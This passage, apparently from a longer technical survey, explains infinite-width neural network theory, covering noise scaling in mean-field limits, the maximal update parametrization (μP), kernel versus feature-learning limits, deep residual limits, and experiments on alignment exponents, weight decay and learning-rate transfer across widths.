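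The noise in one step has variance N^(−2β) for each parameter. Over Nt steps, this adds up to

Nt × N^(−2β) = tN^(1−2β).

If β is above 1/2, this variance vanishes as N grows, and the empirical measure converges to the same deterministic limit as without added noise. At β = 1/2, the variance equals t at every width, so each neuron's path is random. The limit of the empirical measure is still deterministic because the noise is independent across neurons, but the mean-field equation for ⟨φ⟩ gains the term ½⟨Δφ⟩, where Δ is the Laplacian. De Bortoli and colleagues predicted the same combination of random paths and a deterministic measure for sampling noise. If β is below 1/2, the noise moves neurons further and further as N grows, and there is no such limit.

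The uniform-in-time error bounds for noisy training apply to the case β = 1/2. Glasgow and colleagues note that these bounds rely on a uniform logarithmic Sobolev inequality, a condition under which the influence of a noisy system's starting point decays exponentially.

The Gaussian correction is more sensitive to the added noise. It describes deviations of order 1/√N, so any other effect of the noise on averages over the population must be smaller than that. The random part of these averages is small enough whenever β is above 1/2, because averaging over N neurons divides its variance by N. This leaves a variance of tN^(−2β), which is then smaller than the Gaussian correction's variance of 1/N.

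The larger effect is systematic. Noise makes a neuron's parameters more spread out, and this shifts the average of any curved function. The average of w², for instance, rises by exactly the added variance, tN^(1−2β), in every run. This shift does not cancel across neurons. It is smaller than 1/√N only if

1 − 2β < −1/2, that is, β > 3/4.

Descours and colleagues prove the central limit theorem under this condition. For 10,000 neurons and t = 1, the quantities have the following sizes.

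| β | Variance added to each neuron | Shift in the average of w², multiplied by √N | Random error in an average, multiplied by √N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 16 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.0006 | 0.06 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At β = 3/4, the shift is as large as the Gaussian correction. Descours and colleagues prove that, for neurons with a single parameter w, the equation for the fluctuation of the average of w² then contains an extra term that grows linearly with time. The slope of this term is the variance of the noise before scaling by N^(−β).

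They describe this as a variance that diverges with time and makes the network's predictions unstable. However, the added term is deterministic, so it moves the centre of the fluctuation and does not by itself make runs differ more from one another. Also, w² measures the spread of the neurons' weights within a network, not the spread of predictions between networks. The same count suggests an extra term ½⟨Δφ⟩_t for other functions φ, which would leave the fluctuation Gaussian but with a non-zero mean. For smaller β, measuring deviations from a mean-field equation that includes the small diffusion term would probably recover the Gaussian correction, but the published theorem doesn't cover this.

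Their simulation used 20,000 neurons with one parameter each and noise of variance 0.01 before scaling. They repeated the training 20,000 times for each β and estimated the limit from a network of 250,000 neurons. The rescaled deviations of the average of w² agreed for β = 0.8, 0.9 and 1, but differed from these for β = 0.75 and 0.6. The gap between β = 0.75 and β = 1 grew roughly linearly with time. Even at β = 0.8, the shift should be 37% of its size at β = 0.75, because it shrinks only as N^(−0.1). A network close to the threshold can therefore satisfy the theorem's condition and still deviate noticeably from the predicted Gaussian.

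With larger steps, added noise builds up over fewer steps. After order N^(1−b) steps, its variance is about N^(1−b−2β), so it vanishes when β > (1 − b)/2. At b = 1, any positive β is enough.

### Larger batches

A batch of B examples divides the variance of the sampling noise by B at every step. With steps of size ε, the variance accumulated by time t is of order εt/B. Training uses n = Bt/ε examples in total, so this variance is of order t²/n and, for a given training time, depends only on the total number of examples. With 10,000 neurons, 10,000 small steps on single examples (b = 0) and one large step on a batch of 10,000 (b = 1) both leave an error of about 0.01.

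If the batch size grows with N at b = 1, the sampling noise vanishes but the steps stay large. Training then converges to full-batch gradient descent on the population with steps of fixed size, rather than to the continuous flow of the mean-field equation.

Larger batches reduce sampling noise but not the randomness from the initial draw. In the earlier example with noisy targets, batches of 20 reduce the contribution of sampling noise to the rescaled variance at t = 1 from 0.056 to 0.003, but the total standard deviation falls only from 0.33 to 0.23.

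Descours and colleagues measured the effect in two experiments. In the first, they trained sets of 1,000 networks with 800 neurons each to tell apart two 40-dimensional Gaussian distributions. After 1,000 steps, the variance between networks in the average length of their input weight vectors fell as the batch size rose from 1 to 20. In the second, they trained sets of 30 ReLU networks with 10,000 neurons each on MNIST and found the same trend for the average output weight of one class after 3,000 steps. The theorem does not cover the MNIST networks, which minimise cross-entropy.

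## Deep networks: which quantities average and which stay Gaussian

In a network with one hidden layer, the output exponent γ determines which of the two limit theorems applies. A network with several hidden layers also has N × N weight matrices between hidden layers. After some training, each of these matrices equals W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ is its random initial value and ΔW is the change made by training. When the matrix multiplies the activations of the layer below (the outputs of that layer's neurons), the central limit theorem determines the size of the W₀ term, and the law of large numbers determines the size of the ΔW term. The two terms therefore need to be scaled by different powers of N.

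### Why training changes add up faster than random weights

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) derives both sizes for a vector x of N activations of order one. Suppose first that a matrix A has independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. The terms in each entry of Ax then have random signs and mostly cancel:

(Ax)_i = Σ_j A_ij x_j has variance Σ_j x_j², which is of order N,

so (Ax)_i is of order √N.

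A gradient step on one example instead changes the matrix by a multiple of an outer product uvᵀ, whose entries are u_i v_j. The vector v contains the activations of the layer below on that example. The vector u contains the gradients with respect to the pre-activations, the weighted sums that the neurons receive before they apply σ. Multiplying x by the outer product gives

(uvᵀx)_i = u_i Σ_j v_j x_j ≈ u_i × N × (the average of v_j x_j),

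which is of order N unless the average is zero. It usually isn't, because v and x are activations of the same neurons on two examples, or on one example at two times.

The alignment exponent is the power of N in these results, 1/2 for the random matrix and 1 for the outer product. With 10,000 neurons and entries of order one, the random matrix produces values of about 100, and the outer product produces values of about 10,000. To keep the pre-activations at order one, the initial weights must be about 1/√N = 0.01 and their changes about 1/N = 0.0001. A 1% change in each weight can therefore affect the next layer as much as the initial weights do.

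Once training has begun, x is no longer independent of W₀, because backpropagation sends gradients down through the transpose of the same matrix. *Tensor Programs V* shows the effect with a simple case. Let the entries of A have variance 1/N, and let x = Aᵀ1, where 1 is a vector of ones. Then

(Ax)_i = Σ_j A_ij² + Σ_j Σ_(k≠i) A_ij A_kj.

The first sum converges to 1 by the law of large numbers, and the second converges to a standard Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The result has mean 1 instead of 0, but it is still of order one, so the √N rule holds despite the correlation.

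The same distinction matters in transformers, the networks behind current language models. They compare pairs of vectors, called queries and keys, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the d products. This sum is usually divided by √d, which is right for unrelated vectors. But training correlates queries with keys, so *Tensor Programs V* divides by d instead.

### Learning rates for each layer

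The maximal update parametrization (μP) turns these sizes into rules for each layer. It keeps all activations at order one and lets training change every layer's contribution as much as possible without making anything diverge. Yang and Hu (2020) introduced it for stochastic gradient descent in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. *Tensor Programs V* extended it to Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. The table gives the powers of N, up to constant factors, for a network with d inputs and N neurons in every hidden layer.

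| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 1/d | N | 1 |
| One hidden layer to the next | 1/N | 1 | 1/N |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/N² | 1/N | 1/N |

Training correlates the output weights with the activations they multiply, so the initial values of these weights and their changes must both be of order 1/N. The gradient with respect to an output weight is an activation, which is of order one, so gradient descent needs a learning rate of 1/N.

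Gradients for the lower layers pass through the output weights and are of order 1/N. The weights between hidden layers should also change by order 1/N, so their learning rate stays constant as N grows. Each neuron in the first hidden layer sums over only d inputs, however wide the network is, so its weights can change by order one. This requires a learning rate of order N. Biases follow the same learning-rate rule. With Adam, the size of the gradient cancels out, so the learning rate equals the desired size of the change.

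A single learning rate cannot do this with standard initial weights, whose variance is 1/N in the output layer. *Tensor Programs V* considers a linear network with one hidden layer and output (V·U)x, where the entries of U have variance 1 and those of V have variance 1/N. One gradient step with learning rate 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ is a number of order one. The new output contains the term θ(U·U)x, which grows in proportion to N. Reducing the learning rate to 1/N keeps this term at order one, but the term from updating the input weights, (θ/N)(V·V)x, then vanishes as N grows. Under μP, both terms are of order one.

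### Widening the hidden layers from 1,000 to 4,000 neurons

Suppose a network with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer trains well, and we want to widen these layers to 4,000. The table shows the factor by which μP changes each setting.

| Weights | Initial standard deviation | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs to first hidden layer | × 1 | × 4 | × 1 |
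| One hidden layer to the next | × 1/2 | × 1 | × 1/4 |
| Last hidden layer to output | × 1/4 | × 1/4 | × 1/4 |

If all activations are about 1, initial weights of about 0.032 between two hidden layers of width 1,000 give a random sum of √1,000 × 0.032 ≈ 1. At a width of 4,000, weights of about 0.016 give the same result. Changes of 0.001 per weight add up to 1 across 1,000 neurons, but across 4,000 neurons they must shrink to 0.00025. Halving them, as for the initial weights, would double their effect on the next layer, and keeping Adam's learning rate unchanged would quadruple it. But dividing Adam's rate by four in every layer would make the first hidden layer learn at a quarter of its former speed.

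These rules let practitioners choose learning rates on a small network and reuse them on a large one. *Tensor Programs V* trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

In a larger test, a 6.7-billion-parameter language model reached a validation loss of 1.98 with settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter version, compared with 2.03 in a second run with the original settings. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of μP, because the second run mistakenly used a different form of attention and had lower numerical precision.

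A limit theorem does not fully explain this success. If the small network were already close to its infinite-width limit in every respect, the large one would perform no better. *Tensor Programs V* concludes that the best settings converge much faster with width than the trained function does, but does not explain why.

### What is random in the μP limit

Yang and Hu take N to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed. The steps do not become small, so time remains discrete. The limit contains random and deterministic quantities side by side:

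| Quantity | Before training | During training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-activation of one neuron | Gaussian | Random, generally not Gaussian |
| Average product of activations on two inputs | Deterministic | Deterministic, but changing |
| Output | Zero | Deterministic for a given order of examples |

The output starts at zero for the same reason as in the shallow mean-field limit. Propagation of chaos also holds here, so averages over a layer's neurons remain deterministic at every step.

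The first training step shows why individual pre-activations stop being Gaussian. In a network with two hidden layers and a learning rate constant of 1, the pre-activations of the second layer after this step are

W₀x + e₀ (x₀·x/N) g₀.

Here x₀ and x are the activations of the first layer before and after the step, e₀ is the error (target minus output), and g₀ is N times the gradient of the output with respect to the second layer's pre-activations. The factor x₀·x/N is an average and converges to a constant. Each entry of g₀ is the product of N, an output weight, and σ′ at the neuron's initial pre-activation, so the entries are not Gaussian when σ is nonlinear. The term W₀x is not Gaussian either, because x depends on W₀ᵀg₀. As in the example with Aᵀ1, this dependence adds a multiple of g₀ to a Gaussian part.

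Yang and Hu isolate the second effect by replacing W₀ᵀ in the backward pass with an independent random matrix. W₀x then stays Gaussian, but the network has a different infinite-width limit than it does under ordinary backpropagation.

As in shallow networks with step exponent b = 1, sampling noise does not average out over a fixed number of large steps, so the output is deterministic only for a given order of examples.

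### Kernel limits and feature-learning limits

μP is one of many possible scalings. Yang and Hu classify all those in which each layer's prefactor and initial variance, and a common learning rate, are powers of N. (Changing a layer's prefactor and variance together has the same effect as giving it a separate learning rate.) They exclude scalings that make activations or outputs diverge and those in which the output never changes. In the remaining ones, training changes the activations of the last hidden layer by order N^(−r), with r ≥ 0.

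The features move in the limit if r is zero, and the network is in the kernel regime if r is positive. There is no stable limit in between, such as one that adds a quadratic correction to the kernel equation. The tangent-kernel scaling has r = 1/2, as does the standard scaling in common software once its learning rate falls as 1/N, which it must to keep the output from diverging.

This split occurs because a vanishing change in the activations affects the output only to first order, so each update is linear in the error. When the pre-activations change by order one, the curvature of σ matters. For example, doubling the learning rate doubles the change in a pre-activation after the first step, but not the change in its tanh, which is bounded. Under kernel gradient descent, the change in the output after that step would be proportional to the learning rate.

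The theorem requires a nonlinear activation, and Yang and Hu prove it for tanh and a smooth approximation of ReLU. It fails for a linear network with one hidden layer in which only the input weights are trained, because the features can change while the output follows a kernel equation.

A stable feature-learning limit must also start from an output of zero. With output weights of order 1/√N, the initial output would be Gaussian and of order one. But gradient descent moves the features in the direction of the output weights, so a feature change of order one would change the output by order N × 1/√N = √N. The output weights must therefore be smaller, which makes the initial output vanish in the limit.

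The converse does not hold, because shallow networks with γ between 1/2 and 1 also start from an output of zero but are in the kernel regime. Golikov's corrected mean-field limit has both a random initial output and moving features, but only because it adds a separately scaled copy of the initial function. No choice of powers of N can reproduce this addition, so the limit is not a counterexample to the classification.

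The split matters in practice for pretraining, where one trains a network on one task and then fits a new output layer for another. In a kernel limit, training on the first task has no effect, because the average products of the features stay the same as at initialization. Yang and Hu compared kernel and feature-learning limits on learning word embeddings and on classifying handwritten characters from a few examples. The feature-learning limits outperformed both the kernel limits and the finite networks, and the finite networks approached the feature-learning limits as width grew.

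### Dividing by N in every layer

A simple way to extend the mean-field limit from one hidden layer to deeper networks is to have every neuron after the first hidden layer average over the layer below. Dividing by N in this way amounts to using Gaussian weights with variance 1/N². The random part of each pre-activation is then an average of mean-zero terms, which vanishes by the law of large numbers. Yang and Hu point out that earlier multilayer mean-field theories did not cover the usual Gaussian matrices with variance 1/N, which have a central-limit effect.

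Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2021) study these networks in *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* and call them integrable parametrizations. Each random matrix after the first layer multiplies the signal by 1/N × √N = 1/√N. With 10,000 neurons per layer and the tanh activation, the activations are of order 1 in the first hidden layer, 0.01 in the second and 0.0001 in the third, and the output is of order 0.000001. Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation.

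Hajjar and colleagues prove that with three or more hidden layers and the usual mean-field learning rates, the infinitely wide network's output stays at zero throughout training. Golikov had reached the same conclusion. This happens because a weight matrix changes noticeably only if both the activations below it and the gradients above it have their normal size. The single matrix between two hidden layers meets both conditions, but with three hidden layers, the lower of the two matrices between them receives a vanishing gradient and the upper one receives vanishing activations, so training never starts.

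Larger constant learning rates do not help. Rates large enough to start training make the pre-activations explode at the second step, because the first update has already replaced the vanishing random signal with a correlated one. Training works if only the first step uses such a large rate. For ReLU networks with three hidden layers, the first step needs a learning rate of order N² for the input and output weights and N^(5/2) for the others. From the second step on, the rate must fall to order N for the input and output weights and N² for the others. These rates apply to weights of order one with explicit prefactors 1/N. The proofs require a smoother activation than ReLU, but the experiments of Hajjar and colleagues support the ReLU rates.

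After the large step, the network behaves like a μP network with the initial weights subtracted from its hidden matrices. Integrable parametrizations therefore lack the central-limit term W₀x. Yang and Hu report that Gaussian initialization was crucial for performance in their experiments. Starting with weights of non-zero mean also avoids the vanishing signal, but Hajjar and colleagues show that all entries of a hidden matrix then receive the same update in the limit, which hampers learning.

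### One typical neuron

The neurons of a hidden layer become independent copies of each other, so a single typical neuron can describe the whole layer. Dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists first developed for spin glasses (magnets with random interactions), provides this description throughout training. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) gives the theory's equations for networks of any depth.

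For the second hidden layer in the μP example above, with one training example per step, the pre-activation of a typical neuron at step t is

h(t) = u(t) + Σ_(s<t) [R(t, s) + e(s) C(t, s)] g(s).

- u(t) is the Gaussian contribution of the initial weights. Its covariance between steps t and s is C(t, s), the average product of the lower layer's activations at those two steps.
- e(s) C(t, s) g(s) is the effect of the weight change at step s, where e(s) is the error and g(s) is the neuron's rescaled gradient.
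- R(t, s) g(s) arises because the gradient at step s passed down through the same initial weights. R(t, s) measures how strongly an activation in the lower layer at step t responds, on average, to the signal it received from above at step s.

C and R are averages over neurons, so they are deterministic, whereas u and g vary from neuron to neuron. The gradient g follows a similar equation, with the roles of the layers above and below swapped. One can solve the equations step by step, because the averages up to step t determine the distribution of h(t), which then determines the averages for the next step.

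In the shallow mean-field limit, only a neuron's starting point is random. In a deep network, the neuron also receives a new value of u at each step. The matrix W₀ never changes, but the activations in the layer below do, so each step combines the entries of W₀ differently. Yang and Hu's theorems make this description rigorous for networks of fixed depth trained for a fixed number of steps.

The initial random part and the trained part are both visible in the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. The random part produces a continuous bulk, and the outer products from training can add a few larger values outside it. Lauditi and colleagues observed this pattern in convolutional residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the bulk stayed in place and the outliers developed similarly at widths of 256 and 2,048.

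The description assumes that the width is much larger than the number of examples used in training. Lauditi and colleagues found that in tasks with many possible outputs, such as language modelling or ImageNet classification, training reshaped the whole bulk instead of adding a few outliers.

### Residual networks of growing depth

In all these limits, the number of layers stays fixed while the width grows. Residual networks allow both to grow, because each block of layers adds only a small contribution to a running vector h. The same choice between averaging and central-limit scaling then applies to the sum over blocks, with the number of blocks, L, in place of N.

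In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) study blocks with a single weight matrix and divide each block's contribution by √L. The initial random contributions then add up to order one, and in the limit each coordinate of h follows a random walk from layer to layer. Training changes each block's contribution by only about 1/L, but these changes share a common direction, so they also add up to order one.

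Great depth makes the effect of reusing W₀ᵀ in backpropagation negligible. In the infinite-width limit, Yao and colleagues find that this reuse changes each block's contribution by about 1/L² during training, so its total effect over L blocks is about 1/L. On CIFAR-10, they compared ordinary training of width-128 networks with training in which the backward pass started from independent random weights. The two loss curves nearly coincided even at moderate depth, but not in networks without the factor 1/√L.

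Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, analyse blocks that each contain a hidden layer of N neurons, as in most current architectures. They divide by L instead of √L, so the initial random contributions average out across blocks. If D is the length of the running vector h, the first hidden layer of a block receives pre-activations of the form

(1/√D) Σ U_j h_j + (1/D) Σ ΔU_j h_j,

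where U_j is a random starting weight of order one and ΔU_j its rescaled change. The first sum becomes Gaussian, while the second is an average. As L, N and D grow, the output becomes deterministic. The coordinates of h become independent copies of one random process, whose randomness comes from the matrices that link h to the network's input and output.

After a fixed number of gradient steps, the difference from this limit is, with high probability, at most of order

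1/L + √(D/(LN)) + 1/√D.

The first term comes from replacing discrete layers with a continuous path. The second comes from the remaining randomness of the L × N hidden neurons. Depth helps average it out, so N need not be much larger than D. The third comes from the finite length of h. The theorem requires a smooth activation, clipped gradients, and D to grow no faster than N.

The number of parameters P is proportional to L × N × D. With the best shape for each P, this bound falls as P^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as many parameters. Chaintron and colleagues confirmed the second and third terms for the hidden vector by training small tanh networks for 15 steps on 10 examples. The output converged faster, and they conjecture that its second term is D/(LN), without the square root. The best rate would then be P^(−1/5), so halving the output error would take 32 times as many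 parameters. With the constants they fitted, a network with 50 blocks and N = D = 2,000 has a typical error of about 0.13 in the hidden vector and 0.02 in the output.

The constants in the proved bound grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only for short training on small datasets, unless the network is enormous.

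## What trained networks of finite width show

The theorems behind μP hold the number of training steps and examples fixed while the width N goes to infinity. Language models are far from this limit, since networks a few thousand neurons wide process billions of tokens (word fragments). Experiments can check whether two predictions still hold: that weight updates stay correlated with the activations they multiply, and that networks with different random seeds approach the same function as they get wider. The seed fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the examples.

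### Measuring alignment

Training changes a layer's pre-activations by

Δh = ΔW x + W₀ Δx,

where W₀ contains the initial weights, ΔW their change, x the current activations of the layer below and Δx the change in those activations. The alignment ratio of a matrix A and a vector x is

‖Ax‖ / (‖A‖ ‖x‖),

where each norm is the root mean square of the entries. The alignment exponent is the power of N with which this ratio grows. Infinite-width theory predicts the following exponents.

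| Product | Hidden layers | Output layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ΔW x | 1 | 1 |
| W₀ Δx | 1/2 | 1 |

The output layer differs because gradient descent moves the features in the direction of the output weights.

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, questioned whether these values hold throughout training. If the exponent of ΔW x is 1, Adam's learning rate for hidden weights must fall as 1/N, but if it is 1/2, a rate of 1/√N is still stable. They trained transformers with up to 26.8 billion parameters for 50,000 steps and measured the alignment of the full weights, W₀ + ΔW, in models of three sizes. At a width of 4,096 with Adam, the alignment exponent started at 1/2 and then varied widely. In the output layer it peaked above 0.9 under μP, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 under standard initialisation. In the fully connected hidden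 layers it never exceeded 0.8.

These intermediate values don't refute the theory. If W₀ and ΔW each contribute 1 to the pre-activations at a width of 4,096, with the update perfectly aligned, the entries of W₀ are about 1/64 and those of ΔW only 1/4,096. W₀ then dominates the norm of the full matrix, so the measured exponent is 0.54 even though the exponent of the update is 1. Constant factors also change an exponent computed from a single network. A ratio of N/10 has exponent 1, but its logarithm to base N is 0.72 at this width.

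Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, therefore measured the two products separately and compared widths. They trained transformers with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Their main measure is a ratio that uses the operator norm of A, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector, in place of ‖A‖. If the predicted exponents are right, this ratio does not depend on width. It fell during training, but even after about 2,000 batches it scaled as a power of width with an exponent much closer to 0 than to −1/2, the exponent that would indicate a loss of alignment.

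This test is less strict than it looks for hidden layers, because a square matrix of independent random entries stretches vectors in one direction at most about twice as much as typical vectors. The ratio is therefore about 1/2 at every width, even without alignment. The direct measurements of ΔW x are stronger evidence. The size of ΔW x followed the predicted powers of N in fully connected networks, even at widths up to 512, and in transformers trained with Adam.

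### Why the best learning rates fall as 1/√N

Under standard initialisation, all weights except those of the first layer have variance 1/N, and practitioners usually choose one learning rate η for the whole network. In the first gradient step, each output weight changes by about η. The sum over N aligned terms then changes the output by ηN. Gradients for the hidden weights pass through output weights of size 1/√N, so hidden weights change by η/√N and pre-activations by η√N. For 10,000 neurons this gives:

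| Learning rate | Change in the output | Change in hidden pre-activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/N = 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1/√N = 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| N^(−1/4) = 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 |

The learning rate must fall at least as fast as 1/N to keep the output finite as the width N grows, but in that limit the features stop changing during training. In practice, the best rate often falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√N, so going from 256 to 16,384 neurons divides it by about 8 instead of 64.

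Based on their measurements, Haas and colleagues reject a loss of alignment as the explanation for the gap. They also reject the "catapult" effect, in which a temporary rise in the training loss moves the network to a region where larger steps are stable. They find that in a linear network with standard initialisation and squared error, this effect still requires learning rates of order 1/N.

They attribute this to the loss function. With squared error, the gradient with respect to the output is f − y, so an output that is too large by 100 causes a correction of 100, and training blows up. With cross-entropy, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, so it stays finite, as in Golikov's "sym-default" limit. Haas and colleagues prove that for stochastic gradient descent with learning rates between 1/N and 1/√N, the outputs diverge as N grows but the activations and gradients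 remain stable. At 1/√N, all hidden layers after the first learn features. If the learning rate scales as any larger power of N, the hidden activations diverge too.

Experiments with stochastic gradient descent agree well with this account. In fully connected networks up to 16,384 wide, the best learning rate fell with width N roughly as 1/N for squared error and 1/√N for cross-entropy. In transformers up to 4,096 wide, it also fell as 1/√N. The theory also implies that the choice of loss should matter less under μP, where the outputs don't diverge. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gap in training accuracy between the two losses was much smaller under μP than under standard initialisation.

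With Adam, cross-entropy is only part of the explanation. Adam normalises the gradients, so the hidden layers need a learning rate that scales as 1/N, and the best rate for deep fully connected networks typically fell at least this fast. For transformers, the best rate still scaled as about 1/√N, but the exponent moved towards −1 when Haas and colleagues removed the trainable scale factors of the normalisation layers. Each of these factors multiplies one activation instead of entering a sum over N terms, so its ideal learning rate does not fall with width. A single rate for the whole network is therefore a compromise between these factors and the hidden layers.

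### Alignment within a single step

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, come to a different conclusion about alignment. They trained language models of the LLaMA type up to 2,048 wide and measured how much one step changes a layer's output Y relative to its size:

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (alignment of the step / alignment of the weights) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

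Here ΔW is the change in a single step. μP assumes that the step has alignment exponent 1 and that the weights have exponent 1/2. The quotient then grows as √N, so the relative weight change has to shrink as 1/√N to compensate. In the experiments, the quotient scaled as √N only at the very start. It soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks.

The batch size explains much of this. When a step is taken on B examples, each example's own gradient is aligned with its activations and changes the layer's response to it by a term of order N. If the other examples' gradients are unrelated to it, each contributes about √N with a random sign, or √(BN) in total. This interference exceeds the example's own contribution once B is larger than the width N. Each token counts as an example here, and the batches contained 1,048,576 tokens, 512 times the largest width, so the interference could be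 about √512 ≈ 23 times the example's own contribution. This cannot happen in the infinite-width limit, because B stays fixed while N grows.

Gradients also have a common component, which is strongest early in training. If φ is its squared size divided by that of the remaining noise, a simple model by Kosson and colleagues gives a single-step alignment of about

√(1/N + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ)),

on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment and 1/√N is the random level. The values of φ in this table are illustrative.

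| Batch size | φ | Alignment at N = 128 | Alignment at N = 2,048 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0001 | 0.089 | 0.024 |
| 32 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

μP requires the two widths to have the same alignment. With large batches this is approximately true while the common component is strong, but it fails when noise takes over. With small batches it remains approximately true.

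As training replaces the initial weights with accumulated updates, the weights may also become about as aligned with the activations as the updates are.

### What weight decay does

AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient. After a while, this shrinkage balances the growth from the updates. In a simple model with uncorrelated updates, each step then changes the weights by a fraction √(2ηλ) of their size, regardless of their initial values. At the start of training, this fraction depends instead on η and the initial weights.

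If we make a network 16 times wider and divide Adam's learning rate by 16, as μP prescribes, the effect on the relative step size depends on how we scale λ.

| Weight-decay coefficient | Relative step size at the start | Relative step size late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | × 1/4 | × 1/4 |
| × 4 | × 1/4 | × 1/2 |
| × 16 | × 1/4 | × 1 |

With an unchanged λ, the relative steps stay smaller in the wide network throughout training. μP prescribes these smaller steps, but they are wrong once the alignment quotient no longer depends on width. Independent weight decay, which here multiplies λ by 16, gives both networks relative steps of the same size late in training. In the LLaMA experiments, the best learning rate transferred well across widths with independent weight decay and poorly with an unchanged λ. Transfer without weight decay was in between. The alignment quotient also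 fell to about 1 without weight decay, so weight decay does not cause the loss of alignment.

Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly acts as a longer warm-up, the period of small steps at the start of training. They tested this by replacing μP's learning-rate scaling with an exponential warm-up. The best learning rate then transferred well across widths, although the method needed some tuning and was less stable at high rates. A linear warm-up over half of training worked less well. In image networks (ResNets) trained on ImageNet, alignment broke down in the same way, but the best rates still shifted with width and the extra warm-up was unnecessary. All these experiments use standard initial weights with μP's learning rates, not the complete μP.

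The middle row of the table is the rule that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*. They want the ratio of each layer's output size to its input size to be the same at every width. In LLaMA-style models, they found that the largest singular value of the trained weight matrices grew approximately as √(η/λ) × N^0.75. With η proportional to 1/N, λ must grow as √N to keep this value constant. The two groups choose different powers because Fan, Liu and colleagues want to preserve the size of the signal, while the other group wants to preserve the relative size of its changes.

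### How far the findings conflict

Haas et al. and Kosson et al. both find that alignment falls during training. They disagree about whether alignment comes to depend on width, but Kosson et al. point out that the two papers measure different updates.

| | Update measured | Amount of training | Dependence on width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haas and colleagues | All change since initialisation | About 2,000 batches | Almost none |
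| Kosson and colleagues | Latest step | 20 billion tokens, about 19,000 steps | Appears soon after the start |

An accumulated update can be well aligned even if every step consists mostly of noise. Suppose that 1% of each step's squared size lies in a fixed direction common to all steps and the rest is independent noise. Over 2,000 steps, the common part's squared size grows by a factor of 2,000² and the noise's by a factor of 2,000, so the common part makes up 95% of the accumulated update's squared size.

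Both sets of measurements can therefore be correct. The practical disagreement is about how large the steps should be late in a long run, and 2,000 batches are too few to settle it. An experiment could settle it by varying width and batch size independently over a long run and measuring both kinds of update.

*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports part of such an experiment for networks that combine attention with state-space layers, which process a sequence through a running memory. When the batch size increased from 8 to 64, the best learning rate rose from about 0.5–0.7 to 1.5, and the shift was the same at widths of 256 and 1,024. This suggests that changing the batch size need not prevent learning rates from transferring across widths, but the runs lasted only 2,000 steps and so provide little evidence about late training. *Spectral Condition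 for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) explicitly assumes a batch size that stays of order one, and its experiments check the resulting scaling across depths rather than widths.

*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) is the most direct follow-up on exponents. Its networks rescale weights and activations to fixed lengths and use no weight decay. The exponents for products with ΔW were much higher for a short initial period, then settled at about 0.5–0.6. Weighting each part of training by how much it reduced the loss gave an average close to 3/4, so they scaled the hidden and output learning rates as N^(−3/4). With this scaling, the best learning rate over 80,000 steps transferred almost perfectly between widths of 816 and 4,080, while under μP-style rules it drifted slightly upwards.

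This is weak evidence for an exponent of exactly 3/4. Over a fivefold range of widths, rates that fall as N^(−3/4) and 1/N differ by a factor of only 1.5. Alignment was also measured at one width at a time, so constant factors can shift the result. The measure was divided by the root-mean-square size of ΔW, and Haas and colleagues warn that this ratio can fall simply because updates accumulate in many different directions.

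For the initial output weights, Shigida and colleagues clearly find an exponent of 1/2, which Everett and colleagues had assumed, whereas Haas and colleagues support the predicted value of 1. The number of outputs can reconcile these findings. A random output matrix with V rows and N columns stretches one direction the most, about 1 + √(N/V) times as much as a typical direction. Shigida and colleagues used a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and a width of 1,224, which makes this factor only 1.11, so no change in the features could align strongly with the matrix. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the factor at the same width is 12.

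This may also explain why a rule that Everett and colleagues found best for language models can fail on images. The rule combines standard initial output weights with μP's learning rates. In Haas and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best learning rate under this rule still changed with width.

### Agreement between random seeds

Suppose the order of the examples is fixed and only the initial weights differ between seeds. Under a scaling with a deterministic limit, such as μP, the output of a network of large width N is usually expanded as the limit plus a random deviation of order 1/√N and a systematic shift of order 1/N. The mean-square difference between the outputs of two seeds is twice the variance across seeds, so it falls as 1/N.

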